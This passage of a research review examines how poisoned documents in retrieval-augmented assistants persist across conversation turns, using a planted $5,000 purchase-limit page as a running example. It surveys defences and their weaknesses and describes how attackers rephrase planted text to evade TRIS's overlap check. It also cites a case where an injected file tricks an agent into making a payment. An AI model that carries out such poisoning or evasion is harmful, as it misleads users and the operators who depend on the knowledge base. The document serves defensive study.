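The models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024. Larger ones did not always recover better. After the plain reset, Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 0.037 on TruthfulQA but 0.272 on MMLU-Pro, where the 7-billion-parameter version had a gap of 0.262.

A more basic difference is that the questions were about public facts, so once the false history was gone, a model could rely on what it had learned in training. The handbook assistant would have to search again and might find the planted page.

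### Adding trusted evidence

In Shnaidman's tests, the user's retraction did not supply the correct answer. In a further condition, the software kept the whole false history but added a block of trusted evidence before the final question. Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 after the plain reset, and the models ranked the user's wrong answer first on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. So a false claim can remain in the history and do little harm if the model also has strong evidence against it.

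Shnaidman describes this condition as an upper bound because the evidence came from the benchmarks' reference answers. The evidence must have nearly revealed the answers, since no model answered more than 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly in clean conversations, but the average with the evidence was 90%.

The employee's message resembles the retraction if she only says that $5,000 is wrong, and the trusted evidence if she also says that the limit is $500 and pastes in the signed policy. But the operator may have good reason to make the assistant favor the handbook over a user's word, since an employee could otherwise raise her own limit just by stating a higher one.

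A RAG assistant would normally look for evidence in its knowledge base, and the search may return the planted page again. The assistant might then report that it has confirmed the $5,000 limit. Even if the search also returns the real page, the conversation history now biases the assistant towards $5,000. Labelling the retrieved passages as trusted would make this worse, because the label would also cover the planted page.

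Wang describes a similar problem with a defence that compares an agent's output with reference answers. The defence works when the references date from before the injection but degrades when they were created afterwards. Useful evidence about the purchase limit would have to come from a source the attacker could not write to, such as the purchasing software that enforces the limit or a copy of the handbook from before the attack.

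### Changing too little or too much

Even when a correction supplies the right information, the model may acknowledge it without fully acting on it. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for help with a memo and later explains that it is an engineering report on a failed launch. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone of a presentation to the board. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time.

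The mistaken interpretation also left more traces in code than in prose, scoring 0.256 in code and 0.125 in prose. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, which makes it harder to edit out. The employee's order note would be easy to rewrite, but a yearly purchasing plan that splits orders around a $5,000 limit would be harder to correct, because replacing the figure would leave the orders split the same way.

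In a small test, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero, and the task success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. Similar instructions failed in Shnaidman's experiments, perhaps because the users there withdrew a claim without giving the model anything from which to rebuild its answer. Lin and colleagues do not present the instruction as a general solution.

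A correction can also lead the assistant to retract correct answers. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports that when a user withdraws one piece of support for a correct answer, models often drop the answer even though other evidence supports it. Suppose the assistant had also said that a $300 keyboard needs no second signature. That is true under either limit, but the assistant might retract it along with the rest after hearing that the $5,000 page is false.

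### When the assistant has already accepted the injection

Removing a planted text from the history doesn't remove what the assistant wrote after reading it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, studied this problem in agents that can take sensitive actions, such as making payments. Before such an action, their software estimates how much each part of the context contributes to it. For a part X of the context C and a proposed action Y,

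influence of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A smaller model computes these probabilities, and the software divides the result by the length of Y. If a tool result influences the action more than the user's request does, another model rewrites the tool result to remove any instructions. The software then replaces everything the agent wrote after the tool result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again.

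In one example, a user asked an agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The file containing the notice also included a false claim that the agent had to make a payment before it could see the full notice. When the software cleaned the file but kept the agent's reasoning, the agent still made the payment, because its earlier text described the payment as necessary. When the software also masked the reasoning, the agent went back to the user's request and looked up the rent payment it needed to change.

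The table shows the effect of masking, averaged over the models and attacks in the tests.

| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and masking | 0.29% | 75.11% |
| Cleaning only | 1.75% | 74.61% |

Without any defence, the same attacks succeeded about 11% of the time on average. Cleaning the injected text therefore prevented most of the successful attacks, and masking prevented most of the rest. The half-point difference in completed tasks is too small to show that masking helps with ordinary work, but there is no sign that masking harms it. Kim and colleagues warn that masking can make it harder to find out later why an agent acted as it did, so an operator would want to keep the original text in a separate log.

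CausalArmor would not correct the handbook conversation. It checks only sensitive actions, and its cleaning step is designed to preserve facts, so the $5,000 limit would remain. But the problem it addresses also arises with false claims, because the assistant's own answers repeat the limit.

### Checking inside and outside the conversation

One possible remedy is to ask the assistant to check its own answer, though the false claim is normally still in the conversation when it does. Wang tested such a check with injected facts, preferences, instructions and personas. Before responding, each model had to verify that its answer did not adopt injected content.

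| Model | Contaminated answers without the check | With the check | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 80% | 14% worse |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 75% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 80% | 20% better |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55% | 45% better |

The GPT-4o-mini rates come from 100 runs each and the others from 20. Claude Sonnet 4's increase is two more contaminated answers, which could easily be due to chance. Wang suggests that the check may give a model an opportunity to reaffirm the injected content.

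In a second experiment, a separate call to a model checked the answer without seeing the contaminated context. This reduced contamination in all eight models tested, by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Only GPT-4o-mini was tested in both experiments. Checking inside the conversation didn't help it, while checking in a separate call cut its contaminated answers from ten to five out of 20. This supports checking in a separate context, but the two experiments started from different contamination rates and had few runs, so they can't establish how much the separation contributes.

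Research on ordinary mistakes gives weaker support for using a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reported that a model reviews its own work better in a fresh session than in the one that produced it. A later analysis, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), excluded one run of uncertain origin and found no significant difference, with F1 scores of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one. The F1 score here combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session may matter more when the conversation contains a deliberate falsehood than when the model has made a mistake.

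A separate check also needs a way to recognise the error. Wang found separate checks most effective against false facts, which a model can compare with what it learned in training. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly found that whether a model retracts an answer depends on whether it internally represents the answer as true. If the false claim is about a private purchase limit, a separate checker would be no better able than the assistant to tell that $5,000 is wrong.

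A checker could still search for the limit with a fresh query. This keeps the $5,000 figure out of the query, but doesn't make the genuine page any more convincing if the search also returns the poisoned one.

### What deletion costs

Starting a new conversation is the simplest way to remove a false claim, but it also discards everything useful in the old one. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) measured the effect of restarting in a guessing game where an assistant asks yes-or-no questions and sometimes misinterprets a reply. After a wrong guess, an assistant that started again needed an average of 41.84 more interactions to find the answer, compared with 8.14 for one using Loci, a method that tries to repair only the faulty steps.

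The difference was much smaller in conversations about tasks such as finding a hotel (3.17 interactions compared with 2.63), probably because the assistant could recover a lost requirement by asking one direct question. The laptop order is more like the hotel search, since the employee can restate it in a sentence. A long investigation that relied on test results or many earlier decisions would take more work to repeat.

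Loci starts from the fact that the user has rejected a guess. It considers every remaining possible answer x and gives it a probability b(x). If x is the true answer, any earlier step that ruled it out must have been wrong. The probability that step i was wrong is therefore

c_i = the sum of b(x) over all answers x that step i ruled out

The software removes a step with a high score, prompts the user about one with a middling score, and keeps the rest. In a controlled version with deliberately inserted errors, the top-ranked step was wrong in 74.4% of failed conversations at the highest error rate. In the free-form game, Morosini and colleagues also asked the model that had made the mistakes to find them. Recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions on average with Loci's ranking than with the model's own, which is another reason to run the repair outside the affected conversation.

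In these tests, the system misunderstood the user, and the user's rejection showed that something had gone wrong. The employee doesn't reject the $5,000 answer, because it gives her the permission she wanted. Loci also needs a list of everything the user might mean. Like AC3, it would miss a false fact that contradicts nothing on that list.

How certain the system must be before deleting a turn depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a turn contains the false claim, H the harm from keeping it if it does, and L the loss from deleting it if it doesn't. Deletion is better than doing nothing when

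p H > (1 − p) L, or p > L / (H + L)

Deleting a claim from the conversation makes sense when pH exceeds (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the claim is false, H is the harm from keeping a false claim, and L is the loss from deleting a true one. If H is nine times L, this happens once p exceeds 10%. Asking a person to check is better than keeping or deleting the claim if the burden of checking is smaller than both pH and (1 − p)L. For the purchase limit, L is low because the assistant can look the figure up again, as long as the operator has already removed the planted page.

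Users can sometimes correct the conversation themselves. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a chatbot that lets people edit earlier turns. In one task from its user study, participants asked about Ireland's GDP in 2021, then said they meant Iceland, and then that they meant 2022. Without editing, the mistaken question and the answers to it stay in the history. Editing suits this kind of slip better than a false limit because the user recognises the slip.

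A record of the passages retrieved at each turn would help the operator find the first false answer, which drew on the planted document, but not the second, which relied only on the first answer. A cautious operator would therefore delete the planted page and everything the assistant wrote after reading it, keep the employee's messages, and have the assistant answer her questions again from a clean knowledge base. The experiments with removed histories and masked reasoning support this approach, but none tested it in a conversation with a poisoned RAG assistant. This repair would also leave in place any message in which the employee had repeated the false limit, and it could not recall an order note she had already sent.

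## Defences at the knowledge base, the retriever and the model

Most published defences act earlier than the repairs in the previous section, and try to keep the $5,000 page out of the knowledge base, remove it from the search results, or stop the language model from repeating it. Researchers usually test them on single questions. If a defence fails at the first turn of the handbook conversation, the false limit is already in the assistant's own answer at the second turn, and a filter on retrieved passages doesn't check that answer.

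### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

One defence is to stop the attacker from adding the planted page to the knowledge base. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, lists dynamic access control and pre-filtering among the input-side defences. To prevent poisoning, access control has to limit who may write documents, though it is often used to limit who may read them. A company could require a second person to approve each handbook change before the system indexes it. This would not stop an insider with approval rights, and it isn't possible for an assistant that searches the open web.

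A provenance record stores who wrote each document, when they wrote it and who approved it. If the system copies that record to every chunk, the retriever can leave out unapproved pages, or accept spending rules only from the finance department. Neither rule depends on a page's content, which helps here because the $5,000 page reads just like a genuine one.

Extra true documents also help, as the enlarged datasets showed earlier, but a private signature rule may appear on only one page.

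### Filtering odd-looking text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, w_1 to w_n, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p(w_i | the tokens before w_i))

A perplexity filter removes texts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally. In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 to calculate perplexity. On Natural Questions, the filter missed nearly every text planted by black-box PoisonedRAG. A language model had written the misleading part of those texts, so they read smoothly.

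Another filter looks for text vectors of unusual length, which can indicate that an attacker has optimised a text for retrieval. It missed these texts too. The benchmark's retriever uses cosine similarity, so an attacker gains nothing from a longer vector. Zhang and colleagues add that a knowledge base mixes texts from many sources, which makes it hard to choose a threshold for either filter.

The paraphrasing defence uses a language model to reword the user's question before the search, so that poisoned texts written for the original wording might no longer match. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 62%.

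A system can also search less often. FLARE, one of the more elaborate RAG designs in the benchmark, first lets the model answer without documents and searches only if the model assigns its answer a low probability. Zhang and colleagues found it strongly resistant to poisoning because it often skipped the search. This would not help with the purchase limit at the first turn, since a model without that information should assign its answer a low probability and search.

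### Changing how the model uses the passages

RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, then collects keywords from those answers and bases the final answer on the highest-ranked ones. A planted passage can therefore influence only the answer drawn from it. The method relies on true passages outnumbering planted ones. In a simple vote with one genuine page on purchase limits, one planted page produces a tie and two planted pages win.

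InstructRAG and AstuteRAG rely on what the model learned in training. InstructRAG prompts the model to explain how its answer follows from the retrieved passages, and to use its own knowledge if they seem unhelpful or harmful. AstuteRAG has the model write down its own knowledge about the question, merge that text with the passages, and answer from the merged version.

TrustRAG clusters the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those that look planted, on the assumption that texts written for the same attack resemble each other. It then prompts the model to answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge.

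The table gives the benchmark's results on Natural Questions. The first two columns of figures are for black-box PoisonedRAG, and the last two give the ASR of other attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy | ASR | ASR of CorruptRAG-AK | ASR of a simple command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 25% | 62% | 83% | 93% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% | 60% | 89% | 94% |
| Vector-length filter | 27% | 61% | 89% | 94% |
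| InstructRAG | 39% | 57% | 62% | 41% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% | 58% | 69% | 42% |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 31% | 26% | 28% |
| TrustRAG | 68% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG more than halved the command's success rate but did little against PoisonedRAG's false claims. They worked best against texts meant to make the assistant refuse, each cutting the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 1% or less.

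RobustRAG did better than its assumption would suggest, since nearly all the passages in the prompt were planted. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of RobustRAG, all seven attacks that aim at a specific wrong answer succeeded between 23% and 31% of the time on Natural Questions, and between 48% and 53% on SQuAD, another question set. Yet they write that the attack success rate still exceeded 50% in most scenarios.

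### What TrustRAG costs

TrustRAG cut the attack success rate to 5%, but Zhang and colleagues call its protection limited because it also removes genuine passages. The system answered 82% of the Natural Questions targets correctly with no attack or defence, and 68% under attack with TrustRAG. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, from 92% to 60%, and on SQuAD, from 93% to 49%.

On the enlarged datasets, TrustRAG could do more harm than the attack. With 30 true texts added per question on SQuAD, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 4% of the time without a defence, and accuracy was 89%. With TrustRAG, the attack succeeded 6% of the time and accuracy fell to 53%. Across the ten enlarged datasets, TrustRAG discarded 89–100% of the genuine passages retrieved under this attack, and often removed all five passages.

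Those percentages probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary documents, because the added true texts all begin with the question and so resemble each other much as planted texts do. The Phantom attack is a better test of the effect on ordinary passages, since its planted texts almost never reached the prompt. In that test, TrustRAG discarded 26% of the genuine passages on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell from 99% to 82%, and 50% on MS-MARCO, where accuracy fell from 97% to 69%.

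RobustRAG had a milder form of this problem. In the Phantom test on Natural Questions, the assistant refused 14% of the questions with RobustRAG and none without it. This is probably because RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, and many passages don't contain the answer, so many of those answers are refusals.

A model that has lost all its passages can still answer questions about well-known facts from memory, but it would have to guess the purchase limit or refuse to answer. Refusing is better than answering $5,000, but an assistant that often refuses questions about the handbook is of little use.

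### TRIS and attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can write texts to get past it. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested this with a defence that makes up to three checks between the retriever and the answering model:

1. A second encoder, different from the retriever's, turns the retrieved passages into vectors. The software sorts them into three clusters and keeps only the largest.
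2. The software compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each passage and discards passages that nearly copy it. If A and B are the two sets of tokens, one measure of overlap is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, with a threshold of 0.8.
3. A language model answers the question without documents and compares each passage with its answer. It removes a passage that strongly contradicts the answer, unless the passage gives evidence of a legitimate update, and keeps any passage it is unsure about.

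By default, the third check runs only when the first two disagree. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 retrieved passages and five planted texts per question. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, the attack success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 74% under attack, compared with 76% without an attack.

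Most of that success came from the second check, which by itself lowered the ASR on Natural Questions to 4%. It catches the part of a planted text that copies the question, so an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing that part. When Bin Munir and colleagues rephrased it, an average of 4.97 of the five planted texts still reached the top 50. The ASR was 45% without a defence and 32% with the first two checks. Running the third check lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers did not test attackers who know the defence's thresholds or which second encoder it uses.

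The third check depends on the model's own knowledge. On ten questions about events after the model's training, it abstained every time and removed none of the 50 genuine passages, while the other two checks removed all 30 planted ones. The $5,000 page would be harder to catch, because the third check would abstain on a private rule and the page does not need to copy the question. The exception for legitimate updates may be another weakness, since a CorruptRAG text presents the true answer as outdated.

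TRIS also needs a long list of passages. With only five, the ASR was between 85% and 93%. Bin Munir and colleagues explain that clustering so few passages is unreliable. The ASR may also be high because five planted texts can fill the whole list, making the largest cluster a planted one, and because the software restores the unfiltered list if the checks remove every passage.

The same study retested older defences under fairer settings. With a better threshold, RobustRAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.7% on Natural Questions and 3.3% on HotpotQA, though its accuracy on Natural Questions was only 36.7%. It needed 31 to 36 model calls per question. Against rephrased texts, TrustRAG with an optional model check had an ASR of 20%, compared with 27% for TRIS, a difference of two questions out of 30. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore withdrew any claim that TRIS resists adaptive attackers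 better. They describe TrustRAG as reranking passages by one learned trust score, which differs from the benchmark's description, so the two studies may have tested different versions.

### Looking for an answer that recurs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for signs that several passages push the model towards the same answer. Their detector is called TRACE, as is an unrelated training method described below. It measures how strongly each token x_i in a passage affects the probability that the model begins a reply y with a phrase such as "Yes, the answer is:":

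influence of x_i = the length of the gradient of log P(y | passage) with respect to the vector of x_i

The gradient measures how the probability would change if the token's vector changed slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. The detector takes the most influential words from each of five passages, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same phrase appears in at least four passages, the detector runs a second calculation with that phrase as the target to check whether influential words still recur.

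With balanced settings, the detector caught 88% of poisoned retrievals and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean ones. The false alarm rate was 39% for 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, because the detector flags agreement between documents even when they are true.

The rate of false alarms matters more when attacks are rare. If one retrieval in 1,000 is poisoned, the share of alarms that are real is

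(0.88 × 0.001) / (0.88 × 0.001 + 0.13 × 0.999) ≈ 0.7%

or about one alarm in 150. Chen and colleagues recommend the detector as a first screen before a closer check, and say that they have not validated it for a single planted document. The $5,000 page is such a case.

### Training the model to choose a source

The other TRACE is a way of fine-tuning a model so that it uses good passages and resists misleading ones. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, had the model answer training questions while a stronger model criticised its answers and a third decided when to stop. These debates, which lasted up to five rounds, produced right answers, wrong answers and cases where the model changed its mind. In simplified form, training on a right answer y+ and a wrong one y− minimises

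−log p(y+) − λ log(1 − p(y−))

The first term makes the right answer more likely, the second makes the wrong one less likely, and λ sets the balance between them. A further term discourages answers that stop too early, such as "First" for "First Lady of the United States". The finished model answers users without running the debate, so the method adds no delay.

Across three types of question, Qwen2.5-7B answered 8–13% correctly before training and 37–48% afterwards when the passages were wrong. With correct passages, its accuracy rose from 66–74% to 87–91%. TRACE therefore avoided the marked trade-off seen in the GRACE tests between accuracy with wrong passages and accuracy with correct ones. AstuteRAG did slightly worse than ordinary RAG when the passages were wrong, answering 7–13% correctly.

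Some of the gain may come from better question answering in general, because the untrained model scored only 26–32% with no passages. Training without the debates also kept most of the gain, with an average accuracy of 62.8% over the six tests, compared with 65.5% for the full method. The passages came with the question sets, so Huang and colleagues did not test a retriever or a poisoning attack.

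They also excluded training questions for which neither the passages nor the model had the right answer. The purchase limit is such a question if the retriever returns only the planted page. The model then cannot reach the correct limit of $500 by choosing between the page and its own knowledge, and its best response would be to say that the limit needs checking.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

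When a defence fails and a user reports a wrong answer, the operator still needs to find the page responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called RAGForensics. Given the question and the reported answer, it retrieves the top K passages and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer. It removes those that would and searches again, until it has found K passages that the model classifies as harmless.

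The tests used 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The tool wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. In two other tests, the attacker knew about the tool and either added a sentence claiming that the text supports the correct answer or inserted the correct answer into the text. The highest error rates in these tests were 4.3% and 4.7%. However, the tool may depend on a capable judge. When Chen and colleagues ran it with the small model Phi-4-mini, it detected 85% to 93% of poisoned retrievals.

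RAGForensics can trace the $5,000 page without knowing the real limit, because its prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the reported answer is correct. It therefore relies entirely on the report. If someone reported $500 as the wrong answer, the same procedure would flag the genuine handbook page, so a person should confirm the error before deleting anything.

Deleting a whole passage can also remove useful information around a false sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, which looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. During normal use, it records the prompt, the document identifiers and the text of each passage. After someone reports the error, it hides one passage at a time and runs the prompt again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. It then repeats the process with sentences and shorter stretches of text.

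On Natural Questions, averaged over six models, RAGCharacter's F1 score for finding the planted characters was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the attack. Between 0.3% and 13% of the characters it flagged had not been planted. For tools that flag whole passages, 92–98% of the flagged characters had not been planted, as expected when the planted words are a small part of a passage. In the handbook case, RAGCharacter might flag the sentence with the $5,000 figure and leave the rest of the page for a person to review.

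### The same defences at the second turn

None of these experiments shows how a defence performs over a whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues' multi-turn test in RAG Security Bench did not include the defences, and the tests of TRIS, both TRACE methods, RAGForensics and RAGCharacter used separate questions. The *TopicAttack* experiment with clean earlier turns is a partial exception, but it tested injected commands, and the poisoned document arrived only at the end of the conversation.

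Suppose the assistant has already given the $5,000 limit and the employee now asks about her laptops. The table shows what each defence would probably do, depending on whether the new search returns the genuine page. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Defence | No page on limits returned | Genuine $500 page returned |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before indexing | Too late for the earlier answer | The same, though the page's approval could count in its favour |
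| Perplexity and vector-length filters | Nothing planted to remove | Keep the page, which then competes with the earlier answer |
| Clustering in TrustRAG and TRIS | Nothing planted to remove | May discard the page |
| RobustRAG | Every separate answer may use the $5,000 in the history | Only one passage supports $500 |
| InstructRAG and AstuteRAG | The model has no knowledge of the limit to use | The model may treat the page as the error |
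| TRACE, the training method | Neither source has the right answer | May help, since training rewards using correct passages |
| TRACE, the detector | No planted passages to detect | No reason to raise an alarm |

The second column assumes that the genuine page competes with a false answer still in the history. The result then depends largely on whether the software includes that history in the extra model calls that some defences make. RobustRAG processes each passage in a separate call, but if every call includes the conversation, all five contain the false limit. The vote could then be four to one for $5,000 even though the search returned nothing false.

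Defences that use the model's own knowledge have a similar problem. AstuteRAG and the third check in TRIS first have the model answer without documents. If the prompt for that answer includes the conversation, the model may repeat the false $5,000 figure as its own knowledge and use it to reject the genuine page. Leaving out the history avoids this, but the system must first rewrite the laptop question so that it makes sense alone, without including the false figure. FLARE might also skip the search if $5,000 in the history makes the model confident enough.

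TRIS's second check and query paraphrasing are no better suited to this turn, because both act on the match between a question and a planted text, and the false limit no longer depends on that match. Deleting or masking the earlier answer, as described in the previous section, would remove the false limit, but the software would need a reason to flag that answer.

### Keeping source labels through the conversation

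Traceback has the same limitation at the second turn. RAGCharacter searches only the passages used in the prompt that produced the wrong answer. If the employee reports the approval of her laptop order as wrong, those passages are all genuine, and hiding them would not correct the answer.

Source labels could connect that approval to the planted page. Each answer would carry a list of the documents it relied on, including those inherited from earlier answers. If S_t is the set of documents that the answer at turn t used directly, its label L_t would be

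L_t = S_t together with L_j for every earlier answer j that it used

At turn 1, the label contains the planted page. At turn 2, it contains the pages about laptops and, through the first answer, the planted page. The label on the order note at turn 3 also contains the planted page. When the operator withdraws that page, the software can find all three outputs, including the answers that don't mention $5,000.

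Labels could also help before anyone reports an error. Suppose the company accepts spending limits only from pages the finance department has approved. A filter that inspects only new search results would find nothing wrong at turn 2. If the earlier answer still had its label, the software could apply the rule to that answer too, and look up the limit again before telling the employee she can order.

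It is hard to tell which earlier answers a new one used. Treating everything in the prompt as used is simple and misses nothing, but the labels would grow with each turn until withdrawing one page put most of the conversation in doubt. Asking the model to list its sources takes little computation, but the model might leave some out. The software could instead borrow Cui and Liu's method and hide an earlier answer to see whether the new one changes. This requires extra model calls, so it would make most sense for decisions such as approvals.

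The labels would have to remain attached through summarising and saving to memory, which often remove a claim's source. They would also need to cover the employee's own messages. If she writes that her order is under the $5,000 limit, the figure would appear to come from her unless it was labelled. A label also doesn't show whether a claim is true. If the provenance record wrongly lists the planted page as approved, later answers that repeat the false limit will also be labelled as approved.
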